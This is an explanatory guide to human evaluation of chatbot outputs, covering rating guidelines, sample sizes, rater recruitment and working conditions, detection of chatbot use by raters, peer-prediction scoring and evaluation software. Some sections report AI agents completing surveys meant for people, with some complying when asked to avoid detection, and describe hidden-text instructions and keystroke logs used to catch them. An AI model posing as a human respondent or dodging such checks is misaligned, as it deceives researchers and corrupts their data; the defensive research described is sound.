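Two raters who don't know each other should now give the same answers. The kind reply gets no, yes, no and yes, and the curt one gets yes, no, no and no. The airline can then pass a reply only if it refuses the fare clearly and contradicts nothing, and report the other two answers separately, so that sympathy can't make up for a false statement.

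Rulings like the one about "usually" tend to come from a pilot. Two people who did not write the questions each judge 20 replies alone, then discuss the ones they disagree on. The author rewrites the guideline, and the pair try it on 20 new replies, because agreement on replies they have already discussed would prove little. Freitag and colleagues added their category for garbled passages after a pilot. They also dropped a "critical" severity level because they expected raters to disagree about where it began. In Kocmi and colleagues' study, the rater marked both parts of one wrong German verb, so a single mistake counted twice, which a line in the guidelines could prevent.

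Even questions that look factual can take several rounds of testing. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wanted to record what research papers disclose about their human evaluations. Two of them tested draft questions in four rounds of five papers each. The team then trained for three weeks, judging ten papers, discussing their differences and judging five more. They ended with 73% agreement.

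Specific questions still miss whatever the airline forgot to ask about. A final open question, such as which reply the rater would rather receive, can capture some of this. It should come last because an overall impression can influence the answers to the narrower questions. The instructions should not hint at the hoped-for result. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study of personalised answers, the instructions asked for an overall preference without suggesting that more personalisation was better.

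### Hiding the source and shuffling the order

Raters who know which company's model wrote an answer may judge the company instead of the answer. Freitag and colleagues removed the names of systems and documents and gave each rater a different random order. Raters may still recognise a model that names itself in its answer or has a distinctive style. A simple test is to ask raters at the end to guess the source. If they do much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

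Order matters most in pairwise comparisons, where a tired rater may favour one side. Suppose that a share *f* of choices go to the left-hand answer whatever it contains, and that the new chatbot wins a share *w* of the remaining choices, with no ties. If the software puts the new chatbot on a random side each time, its measured win rate is

$$(1-f)\,w + \frac{f}{2}$$

With invented values of *f* = 20% and *w* = 55%, this comes to 54%. If the new chatbot were always on the left, it would score 64%. If it were always on the right, it would score 44% and lose. Random placement keeps careless choices from reversing the result, but they still shrink the margin, so the team needs more comparisons to detect it.

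The size of such effects in practice is less clear. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, every rater's share of wins for option A was above half, ranging from 52.8% to 70.0%. This could be because raters tended to choose the first option or because the work in position A was better. A team can check which explanation applies to its own raters by showing them some pairs again with the sides swapped.

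Evidence on how length affects preferences is mixed. Length accounted for much of the lawyers' preference in *JudgmentBench*. Bansal and colleagues found no real difference in length between preferred and rejected answers, but their limit of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) left little room for one. Song and colleagues found that raters working side by side agreed most on the shortest passages. Reporting the result separately for pairs of similar length is a sensible check. Telling raters to ignore length is riskier, because customers have to read the whole reply, and readers surveyed about AI reviews at AAAI-26 did mind the reviews' length.

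Bold type and bullet points might sway raters in a similar way, though direct evidence about people is harder to find. If the team wants to measure formatting, raters should answer a separate question about it. Otherwise, the software should display every answer in the same plain style.

### Choosing a sample size

The number of comparisons depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a formula for a two-sided test. When the team is testing against a win rate of 50%, which is what equal systems would score, it reduces to

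$$n = \left(\frac{0.5\,z_1 + z_2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the true win rate, above 50%, that the team wants to detect. The first *z* is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, the risk of announcing a difference between equal systems. The second *z* is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a true win rate of 55%, the fraction is (0.980 + 0.419) / 0.05, or about 27.97, and its square rounds up to 783 comparisons. An optional correction in the handbook raises this to 803.

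| True win rate, ties left out | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,904 | 6,563 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. With 170 comparisons, a team has 80% power only if the true win rate is about 61% or higher. If it is 55%, the team will miss the difference about three times in four.

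Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, approximates the number of comparisons needed for 90% power by dividing 2.63 by the square of the win rate's margin over 50%. Lee suggests estimating that margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons. In one example, a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50 means that 731 comparisons are needed. A pilot that small is an unreliable basis for a budget, because the 95% interval around its win rate runs from about 42% to 70%. It is safer to set the margin to the smallest improvement that would change the decision. Lee is surely right, though, that an inconclusive result is not evidence that two models are equal.

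The formula counts only comparisons with a winner. If a fifth of judgments are ties, the airline needs 979 judgments to get 783 with a winner. The formula also assumes that judgments are independent, but three raters' judgments of the same pair are not. A standard correction multiplies the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of raters per item and *ρ* is the correlation between their judgments. With three raters and a correlation of 0.3, the airline would need about 1,253 judgments on 418 items. It does better to put each judgment on a new item if raters are the main expense, and to have several raters judge each item if prompts are scarce.

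Scores need a different calculation because their spread matters too. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) estimated that, for two summarisation systems of nearly equal quality, 100 items gave a power of about 20% and 500 items about 50%. With many systems, simulation is easier than a formula. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) needed to rank 24 systems, so it simulated the whole study at various sizes and counted how often each size recovered the right ranking. Sixty participants making 30 comparisons each succeeded in 87% of simulations and 80 participants in 92%, so the study set 80 as the minimum for its 90% target.

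### What published studies report

Such planning is rare. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers in full, all from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 and all using people to evaluate long generated text. They checked each paper for 20 details that a reader would need to repeat or interpret the evaluation. The median paper reported 7. None reported all 20, and none used a power analysis to choose its sample size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) had found only one paper that did so in its sample from a 2019 conference.

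Among papers that gave the numbers, the median was 170 samples and three raters. For the studies that used pairwise comparisons, 170 samples would be enough only if one system won by a fairly wide margin. Almost all papers (98%) named the qualities they asked raters to judge, but only about half included the instructions. About one in ten gave a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval. Only 22% described any procedure to ensure label quality, such as training or a pilot, and 6% described filtering the data afterwards, for example with attention checks. Some of the others may have taken these steps without reporting them.

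Mei and colleagues also see a trend towards using human labels to check automated judges. At EMNLP, a large conference, the share of papers in which people and an automated judge evaluated the same qualities rose unevenly, from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. These exact shares are not very reliable, because they come from a language model that matched human readers on this question only 76% of the time. The team saw no clear improvement in reporting among the papers that checked a judge this way, even though errors in the human labels carry over into the assessment of the judge.

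The paper reports its limitations. It covers three years of one family of conferences, and some of its questions were harder to answer than the overall agreement figure suggests. Not every criterion applies to every study, and a typical study is expected to need 15 or 16 of the 20. An item was credited if it was mentioned at all, whether or not the mention was adequate, so reporting is probably worse than the figures suggest.

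Standard forms for recording this information already exist. Shimorina and Belz published one, the Human Evaluation Datasheet, in 2022, and Belz and Thomson released version 3.0 in 2025. Mei and colleagues object that authors fill in checklists themselves and reviewers rarely check them. They offer a model paragraph about their own study to show that the essentials take little space. They report the team's agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73% in that paragraph but 81% in their methods section.

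## Recruiting raters and keeping their judgments their own

Even a well-designed question doesn't collect a human judgment if the rater passes it to a chatbot. How often this happens depends heavily on where the team recruits its raters. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two crowd platforms. They suspected 8% of participants on one platform and 84% on the other of using a language model.

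### Where raters come from

Mechanical Turk, the best-known open crowd platform, had the higher rate. Teams screen raters there mainly by track record. Xu and Malkin paid about $15 an hour and accepted only people with at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, but this filter evidently did little. About 41% of the participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that a group was working together.

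The other platform was Prolific, a panel that checks participants' identity and lets teams select them by background. Panels like this suit questions about what ordinary customers want, but they are also moving towards expert work. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), experts now make up 30% of Prolific's participants.

In-house staff, such as Nubank's operations analysts or METR's reviewers, know the subject, stay long enough to learn from corrections, and can see confidential material. But there are few of them, and they tend to share their employer's assumptions. If everyone at the airline believes in the 90-day rule, three in-house labels are no better than one. Staff may also recognise the system they are judging, or want it to do well.

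The fourth source is marketplaces for professionals. Firms such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake AI recruit doctors, lawyers and engineers and sell their work to AI developers. Much of that work produces training data, but the same people also write rubrics and grade answers. Benchmarks of professional work, such as OpenAI's GDPval, need raters with this background. The business has grown quickly. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reported in July that Mercor was in early talks to raise money at twice its valuation of nine months earlier, and that its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

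Advertised pay varies widely. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reports offers of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a physicist and $120 for a software engineer. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's count of advertised rates, listed work in law, medicine and finance at $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, for roles open to US residents. Advertised rates are also a poor guide to earnings. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of a little over $4 million a day. This is about $135 each, so most of them must either work short days or earn far less an hour than the attorney's rate.

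### Working conditions and confidentiality

Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, carried in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a writer given the pseudonym Katya. An AI interviewer called Melvin questioned her for Mercor. She then had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. Her first project was writing questions for a chatbot, with ideal answers and long lists of criteria for grading them. Nobody told her which company the work was for. The work stopped after two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that the client's project was over. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an induction call 45 minutes after she signed. She graded real conversations with a chatbot on criteria such as tone and whether it followed instructions, and kept going until she had to sleep.

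Other workers in the feature had similar evenings. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes a passage in which they learn at 7pm that tasks are coming, ask in vain how long the work will last, and swap tips for staying awake. These individual accounts can't show how common such treatment is, but they fit the complaints in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. Those complaints include low wages, unpaid training time, time pressure and unclear evaluation standards.

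Bad working conditions harm the workers first, but they also make the ratings less reliable. A rater who has been grading all evening and fears losing the project will probably grade quickly. When a project stops and restarts with new people, scores from before and after are hard to compare because two groups can mark the same work very differently, as the translation raters did earlier. A team can partly address this by having each new group re-rate a fixed set of old outputs. It can also ask the vendor what raters earn, how long their shifts are, and whether they are paid for training.

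Confidentiality is the other weak point. In March 2026 attackers got into Mercor's systems through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, an open-source library. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta suspended its work with the company, and that the breach may have exposed AI developers' training methods as well as personal data. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reported at least seven class actions by 23 April. One suit, according to an account carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, alleges that Mercor shared applicants' background checks with partners, monitored contractors' computers and passed that data to clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. Any vendor holding the test questions and rubrics can leak them, so it is sensible for an evaluation team to give each vendor only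 part of the test and keep one portion in-house.

### How often raters use chatbots

In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk had used a language model for a summarising task. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* describes a similar task given a few weeks later to 161 people on Prolific, who were asked to summarise scientific abstracts. A classifier trained on model-written summaries and on human ones from before ChatGPT estimated that about a third of the summaries were machine-written. The classifier had no data on whether people had pasted text, yet it flagged 55% of the summaries from people who had and 9% of the rest, which is good evidence that it was detecting real model use.

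Those figures are now old, and summarising abstracts is close to the worst case for language model use, because it is tedious for people and easy for a model. Xu and Malkin set a more ordinary task, a survey in July and August 2025 that asked 250 people in the United States how they felt about drones collecting their data. They flagged anyone who admitted using a language model, who both copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted something into every open-ended question.

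This rule flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples are small, so the 95% intervals are wide (about 3% to 19% and 71% to 91%), but they are far apart. There was no way to confirm that a flagged answer came from a model, and the rule also counts people who only wanted their grammar fixed. Careless clicking might explain some of the admissions on Mechanical Turk, but only two of the 41 people were flagged on an admission alone.

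The tasks and detection methods both differed, so the drop from a third to 8% on Prolific doesn't show that its participants have become more honest.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers instead in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 155 who answered, 100 had collected free-text responses from crowds, most often to evaluate model output, and 44 of those had seen language-model use in their data. The share was 60% among people with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed it. However, researchers already worried about the problem were probably more likely to answer. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in the survey.

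Of the 44, a little over half threw the suspect responses out, and six kept them without any special treatment.

### Agents posing as people

The discussion so far concerns people who paste from a chatbot. An autonomous agent that opens the survey, reads it and completes it is a different threat. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) calls pasting partial mediation and the use of such an agent full delegation, and treats them as two ends of a scale. A person who pastes still sees the question and may change the answer, whereas delegation may leave no human judgment in the label and lets one person run many agents at once.

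Prolific has paid for the largest check so far on whether AI agents are answering online surveys. Its staff and outside academics bought about 5,200 survey responses from a range of companies. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a detector built by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of the responses from 12 companies and about 16% of the 400 from Mechanical Turk. Even the flagged responses looked more like the work of older, scripted bots, because they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When the researchers ran real AI agents through the survey, the agents scored better than people on nearly every measure of quality.

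The 16% and Xu and Malkin's 84% for the same platform can both be right. Xu and Malkin counted people who seem to have used a chatbot, while Prolific counted responses that seem to have been fully automated.

Prolific sells access to human participants, so it benefits if customers believe its participants are human. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown in 2025 that AI agents could complete online surveys undetected, declined to collaborate on the study. He told Retraction Watch that outside researchers cannot verify the result because Prolific has not given them access to the detector. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data and was not involved in the study, called it rigorous and thinks fraud by people is the larger problem.

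In Prolific's own test, the detector caught all 125 agent-completed surveys and wrongly flagged none of the 124 human ones. That is impressive, but zero misses in 125 is compatible with a miss rate of around 2%. The test also covered only five kinds of agent, and someone trying to deceive the detector may use another. The study recruited people with high approval ratings, so it provides weaker evidence about a panel's newest members.

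Prolific's commercial conclusions deserve more suspicion. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), an open letter by Prolific's chief executive, puts the cost of a good respondent at $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplace platforms, after applying a 90% quality threshold. Pricing by usable answer is right, but the figures depend on how Prolific defines quality, and they favour its business model.

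Xu and Malkin tested three commercial agents on their own survey in February 2026. Gemini refused in all 90 attempts because the consent form made clear that the survey was for people. Claude and Perplexity usually completed the basic version when asked just to fill it in or to take a side on technology, but mostly declined when told to avoid detection. When they did finish, they nearly always answered truthfully that an AI had helped. The companies' own training was therefore a safeguard at that time, but a fragile one, because a cheater can switch to an agent that will comply.

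### Defences

The easiest defence is to ask raters not to use AI. In the summarising study, a direct request helped, while a polite hint to use one's own words made almost no difference. Combined with showing the text as an image, the direct request cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin asked people to agree to work without AI, and the number flagged fell from four in 50 to none, though a change that small could be due to chance. The request also stopped Claude's agent in all 30 attempts. One drawback is that people told directly not to use a model kept slightly fewer of an abstract's key terms in their summaries. The team should also tell raters what is allowed, particularly if it openly gives them some AI help.

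Blocking copy and paste may be worse than allowing and recording it, which is what Xu and Malkin recommend. On Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used a model with pasting disabled. Another 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Some participants seem to have switched off the blocking code. Claude's agent was unaffected because it typed its answers, although Perplexity's agent got stuck. Blocking also prevents a team from seeing who would have pasted.

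Such records of keystrokes, pasting and switching between windows were the most useful signal in their study. They miss anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer or photographs the screen, and they can wrongly flag someone who drafts in another program. Claude's agent was detectable because it produced no keyboard events. Speed is a poorer signal than many researchers think. Nearly two-thirds of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey had treated fast completion as a sign of AI use, but the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study took longer than the rest (a median of about ten minutes against six, a difference that could be due to chance). Recording keystrokes is also surveillance, so raters should know about it before they accept the work.

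Ordinary attention checks, such as "select disagree below", no longer stop a language model. In 2025, participants suspected of using one still answered some open questions differently from the others. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, compared with only one of the other 153 participants. When asked the shape of a red ball, suspected users mostly wrote "sphere", while the others mostly wrote "round" or "circle". Such questions become less effective as models change, and a person might sincerely name a scientist such as Alan Turing, so these questions are better for choosing which responses to read closely than for rejecting anyone.

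Another kind of check hides an instruction in white text that only software will read. In a study on Prolific, Rilla and colleagues hid a request to mention hazelnuts, and 16 participants (1.6%) mentioned them. Only two of the 16 had a suspicious score on a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to keep out bots, so different checks evidently catch different people. Several participants passed every check but still gave identical nonsensical answers.

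Identity checks establish who owns an account, which makes it harder for one person to run many accounts. This matters on a platform where two-fifths of participants have neighbouring internet addresses. But the checks don't show who, or what, answers the questions afterwards. Prolific was already advertising its participants as ID-checked in July 2025, when Xu and Malkin began the survey in which they flagged 8% of Prolific participants. A live video session or screen recording would give better assurance, but the expense and loss of privacy are hard to justify except for small, important samples.

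None of these signals is proof, so withholding pay because of one will sometimes punish an honest worker. Xu and Malkin paid everybody. A team can do the same, leave out the doubtful labels, and report the result with and without them.

### Peer prediction

When raters only choose a label, there is no prose to inspect, but peer prediction can still be used. It scores each rater by how informative their answers are about other raters' answers, and it needs no answer key.

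Suppose four people mark the same eight replies "right" or "wrong". Ana and Ben read the fare policy, and both find that only replies 1 and 2 are right. Cara and Dev paste everything into the same chatbot, which marks the first four "right", including replies 3 and 4 by mistake.

The basic score is how often two raters agree about the same reply, minus how often one rater's verdict matches the other's verdict on a randomly chosen reply. The subtraction keeps lazy raters from scoring well. Someone who marks everything "right" will often agree with a lenient colleague, but no more often on the same reply than on a random one, and so scores zero.

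It does not deal with the copiers, Cara and Dev. They agree on every reply and would agree on random ones half the time, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Ana and Ben also agree on every reply, but because they mark most replies "wrong", they would agree on random ones 62.5% of the time. They score 1 − 0.625 = 0.375, which is less than the copiers get.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, repair this by having the team put the items to a chatbot too. The software then compares only replies to which the team's chatbot gave the same verdict. If *k* stands for that verdict and *P*(*k*) for the share of replies that received it, the score is

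$$\sum_k P(k)\,\bigl[A_{\text{same}}(k) - A_{\text{random}}(k)\bigr]$$

where each *A* is a rate of agreement within the group. Say that the team's chatbot gives the same verdicts as Cara and Dev's. Among the four replies it passes, Cara and Dev say "right" every time, so their agreement on random replies is as perfect as on the same one, and they score zero. Ana and Ben still agree on each reply but only half the time on random ones, which gives 0.5. All four raters reject the other four replies, so nobody earns anything there.

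| Pair | Basic score | Score within the chatbot's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben, who read the policy | 1 − 0.625 = 0.375 | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25 |
| Cara and Dev, who copy a chatbot | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 |

Ana and Ben earn their whole score on the four replies that the chatbot passes, because they can tell the right ones from the wrong ones and the chatbot cannot. (With more than two possible labels, the method first learns from the data which pairs of answers count as agreeing.)

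Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real labels, to which they added simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. When the task was to choose the better of two AI answers, the method had an 85% chance of scoring a genuine rater above a cheat, compared with 70% for the basic version. On three tasks about offensive comments, the gain was only one or two points. In many cases, the method beat the basic version with chatbot verdicts on half of the items or fewer.

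These cheats may have been easier to catch than real ones, because they copied GPT-4 on every item and the team's verdicts also came from GPT-4. If a rater uses one model and the team another, some of the agreement due to copying remains. The method also gives no firm guarantee against a rater who forms an opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's. Its most serious limit is that it relies on people agreeing with each other in ways the chatbot doesn't predict. Zhang and colleagues found such agreement with GPT-4 and several smaller models, but as models get better at predicting human judgments, honest raters will score closer to zero too.

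A low score therefore justifies reviewing a rater's work but is a poor reason to dismiss them. Some of the original raters scored below the average cheater, perhaps because their items were hard or because they were cheating too. An expert would also lose points for noticing a mistake that everyone else missed. Weighting raters by accuracy has the same problem.

### From writing tasks to choosing labels

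Nearly all the evidence on how often raters use chatbots comes from writing tasks, but most evaluation work involves choosing an answer. A third of people delegating a summary to a chatbot doesn't imply that a third would delegate a choice, since reading a short reply and pressing "wrong" takes less effort than consulting a chatbot.

Xu and Malkin's data offer some evidence that people do treat writing tasks and multiple-choice questions differently. Their survey included a multiple-choice comprehension question that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered correctly. Only 67% of the suspected chatbot users got it right, compared with 91% of the others. If they had pasted that question into a chatbot too, they should have done better than everyone else. More likely, they used a chatbot for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest. Labels from such raters are still poor, but the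 cause is carelessness rather than the chatbot use that the headline rate suggests.

The distinction between typing and clicking also doesn't hold for harder evaluation tasks. Comparing two long legal memos is about as tedious as summarising an abstract, and a chatbot can do it in seconds from a screenshot. Writing rubrics and explaining verdicts are writing tasks, so the existing evidence applies to them fairly directly. For agents, the distinction is irrelevant because they can both type and click. But nobody has measured how often raters hand pairwise comparisons to a model, so a team that applies either the 8% or the 84% figure to its own raters is guessing.

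Even a modest share of raters who copy a chatbot does particular harm when the team uses the labels to check an automated judge. Suppose honest raters agree with the judge on 80% of items, but a fifth of the raters secretly copy a chatbot that agrees with it on 95%. The team will measure 83% agreement and overestimate the judge. Adding more raters from the same source won't remove the error. For the calibration sample, it is therefore worth paying for raters whose work the team can observe and including a few check items that popular chatbots are known to get wrong.

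## The software that moves work between models and people

A team judging 50 replies can manage with a spreadsheet. At 5,000 replies a day, two people will rate the same reply while another goes unread, a corrected label will overwrite the original, and someone will change the guideline halfway through the week. Much of the software in a large pipeline exists to prevent such mistakes. The rest selects which outputs people should review, and that selection largely determines the pipeline's cost.

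### Records of runs and labels

A pipeline needs to store prompts, outputs and model settings, and track the version of each. Otherwise, an airline that sees its chatbot's pass rate fall from 85% to 80% can't tell whether the chatbot got worse or somebody edited the test questions.

Inspect is an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It writes such a record for every run. According to the institute's *Log Files*, each log holds the task, the model, its settings, and the input, output, target and score for every item. One command extracts the configuration from an old log, and another repeats the run with it. By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests to the model only for the first few calls and for failed ones, so a team that may need them as evidence has to turn on full logging beforehand. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source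 Repository* (2025) describes a companion library of more than 70 ready-made evaluations.

Human labels also need to be stored with the rater's identity and the guideline version. Suppose the airline decides on Wednesday that "usually arranged before travel" counts as a wrong answer. Monday's raters followed a different rule, and without those records nobody can separate their labels from the later ones.

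Corrections should leave the original label in place. When someone edits a score in Inspect, the log keeps the old value along with the editor's name and reason. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, had three people label each sample and sent unresolved cases to further reviewers. It stored the final labels separately from the individual ones, because overwriting the individual labels would have hidden the disagreements.

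In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a rater judging 60 episodes of AI agents at work pressed "n" instead of "y" three times. Fixing those entries raised the rater's agreement with the automatic verdicts from 0.791 to 0.921 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study kept an audit trail and reported both figures, which is the right practice because correcting slips found only among disagreements always raises the agreement score.

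### What the rater sees

Raters can judge only what they see on the screen, and Prodigy, a labelling tool, lets teams build their own screens. *Engineering a human-aligned LLM evaluation workflow with Prodigy and DSPy*, a worked example from Prodigy's maker, Explosion, shows a model's summary of a medical case alongside the source document and a human summary, with separate pages for accuracy, completeness and conciseness. AURA-Eval's raters had the full rubric in view throughout.

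Agent runs need more preparation. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for the cause of a fault in data, turns each run into a card showing the reported symptom, the numbered investigation steps and the agent's conclusion. The software leaves the automatic scores off the card but stores them for later comparison. So far the team has tested the form only with 15 cards and simulated raters, which can reveal faults such as a broken button but can't show whether people would find a question confusing.

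The screen can also show raters information they shouldn't see. In one part of *Human Interventions as Labels*, a rater who was also the study's first author could see episode identifiers ending in a code that gave away the correct answer. The rater reports not having noticed, and later rounds used meaningless identifiers. A model's suggested answer is a more obvious leak. Label Studio, a widely used labelling tool, can fill in predictions for raters to correct. This saves time when producing training data, but evaluators should leave it off.

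### Assigning the work

The queue determines who gets which item. HumanSignal's *Project settings*, the documentation for Label Studio's paid edition, describes two modes. In automatic mode, the software gives each item to whichever raters are free until the item has enough labels. In manual mode, a manager assigns items to named people. Manual assignment suits items that need a fares specialist, and it can keep people from rating work they have a stake in, such as replies they wrote or edited.

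Automatic assignment needs a time limit. When a rater opens an item, Label Studio reserves it for that rater, by default for one day. If the limit is too long, raters who open items to look for easy ones leave the hard ones locked. If it is too short, a slow rater loses the reservation and someone else adds an extra label. A cap on items per person stops a few fast raters from supplying most of the labels.

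Label Studio can also present check items at the start, mix in more later, and pause anyone who scores below a threshold. The team chooses how many check items raters must complete before the software can pause them, and a low number risks pausing good raters by chance. A rater who is right 90% of the time has about a 7% chance of falling below an 80% threshold on ten items. With 12 such raters, the software is more likely than not to pause at least one.

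Access control protects customers' data and the raters' independence. Label Studio has five roles, from owner to annotator, and annotators can't see other people's labels or the agreement scores. Someone rating a reply's tone doesn't need to see the booking reference. A team testing for dangerous content, such as instructions for making a weapon, can limit it to staff who have agreed to read it. Logs from other people also carry a security risk, because repeating an Inspect run executes code named in its log. The institute advises doing this only with trusted logs.

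### Connecting scores to releases

Nobody has to act on a falling score unless a decision depends on it. Langfuse's *How to build an LLM evaluation strategy* shows how the company's evaluation platform can test every proposed code change and block those that score below 95%. The guide recommends using tens to low hundreds of items so that the tests run quickly.

A fixed threshold on so few items will often give the wrong result. A chatbot with a 95% chance of passing each of 100 items will score below 95% in about 38% of runs, even if it hasn't changed. Using a lower threshold for everyday changes and a larger test before each release would block fewer good changes.

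### When to send an item to a person

IBM's EvalAssist helps people write and test the criteria an automated judge needs before it can do the first round of scoring (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, *EvalAssist*, 2025). A user writes a criterion, enters some outputs with their expected verdicts, and compares these with the judge's verdicts. The tool repeats each judgment with the options in a different order and flags any verdict that changes. The user can then export the criterion as code and run it on a large set of outputs. More than 700 people at IBM had used the tool by 2025. Some wrote criteria that fit a single example too closely, while others wrote criteria so vague that the result depended on how the judge interpreted them. Testing a criterion on outputs that its author did not pick would expose both faults.

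One reason to escalate an item is that the judge is unsure. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), the judge gives no verdict when its confidence is below a threshold. Human-labelled items are used to set the threshold so that the remaining verdicts agree with most raters at a promised rate. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) shows why the labels are needed. It tested GPT-4 without them, accepting verdicts at 85% confidence to get 85% agreement with people, and on two of the four datasets, no run met the target.

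A judge model's confidence is of little use for some kinds of output. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which sends low-confidence verdicts to a stronger judge instead of a person, found that every language model it tested was confident when judging prose with no reference answer, even though its accuracy was close to chance.

High stakes justify escalation even when the judge's confidence is high. The airline might have a person check every reply that promises money. Complaints are also useful because they reveal faults that nobody anticipated, but they arrive late and only from customers who notice a problem. If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that no refund is available, the customer may believe it and not complain.

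### Disagreement between judges in a deployed system

Disagreement between several judges is another warning sign. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) describes a company pipeline that generates questions about a telecom customer database and the queries to answer them. Its results feed into a tool that about 30 analysts use each day. The last stage was an automated judge, GPT-4o mini, and analysts kept finding sound queries among those it had flagged.

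Two of the researchers relabelled 234 queries, most of which the judge had flagged. They found 192 to be sound, but the judge had flagged 148 of those. About two-thirds of these false alarms occurred because the judge treated only grades A to D as valid and faulted queries for including other codes in the column, such as "E".

The company now uses Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model on its own servers, for routine judging. It agreed with the human labels about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 did, at roughly 1/300 of the cost per call. In high-stakes runs, a person decides unless Qwen, Opus and GPT-5.4 mini all agree. The three judges agreed on 89.7% of the 234 queries, and kappa with the human labels was 0.79 on those queries, compared with 0.73 for a majority vote of the same judges on all the queries. Liu and colleagues point out that the stricter rule sends the hard cases to people and does not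 improve the judging itself.

Adding another judge can make such a rule too expensive by sending more queries to people. When GPT-4o mini also had to agree, the panel would have left 71% of the queries to people. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini disagreed on 154 queries, and GPT-5.4 mini was right on 142 of them, so the older model's dissent was rarely useful. The split between Qwen and GPT-5.4 mini was much closer, at 12 to 7. Liu and colleagues recommend checking for lopsided disagreements before adding a judge.

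The human labels came from the researchers, but an outside annotator who had not seen those labels agreed with them on 95.7% of the queries. The sample is a greater limitation because it contains many disputed cases. The three judges would probably agree more often on ordinary ones.

### Why the random audit has to stay

Suppose the airline's reviewers find 80 faulty replies a day among the escalated ones, and a month later they find 40. The chatbot may have improved, or the judge may have become more confident about its mistakes. The airline can't tell which from the escalated replies alone, so it also has to review replies chosen without regard to the escalation rules. It has to do this even when the rules work well, because it can confirm that they work only by checking the replies they let through.

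Some errors get past the rules that decide which answers people review. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked three small open-weight models questions about companies' financial filings, then asked each question eight more times. A rule based on consistency would have accepted the original answer when all eight new ones matched it, but 15% to 23% of these accepted answers were wrong. Wang also compared ways of choosing 20% of one model's answers for review. Choosing at random caught 20% of the errors, and using the model's own estimate of whether it was right caught 37%. A classifier that uses the model's internal activity did best, catching 45%, but this still left more than half of the errors unreviewed. The percentages will differ for stronger models.

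In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, people checked 450 of a judge's verdicts without seeing its scores or reasons. They rejected 22 of the 225 answers the judge had passed and accepted 9 of the 225 it had failed, so reviewing only the failed answers would have missed the more common kind of mistake.

Escalated items also give a misleading estimate of the judge's reliability. GPT-4o mini's kappa was 0.04, barely above chance, on Liu and colleagues' sample of mostly flagged queries, but 0.42 on 200 random ones. To combine escalated and random items in one estimate, a team has to weight each item according to its chance of selection.

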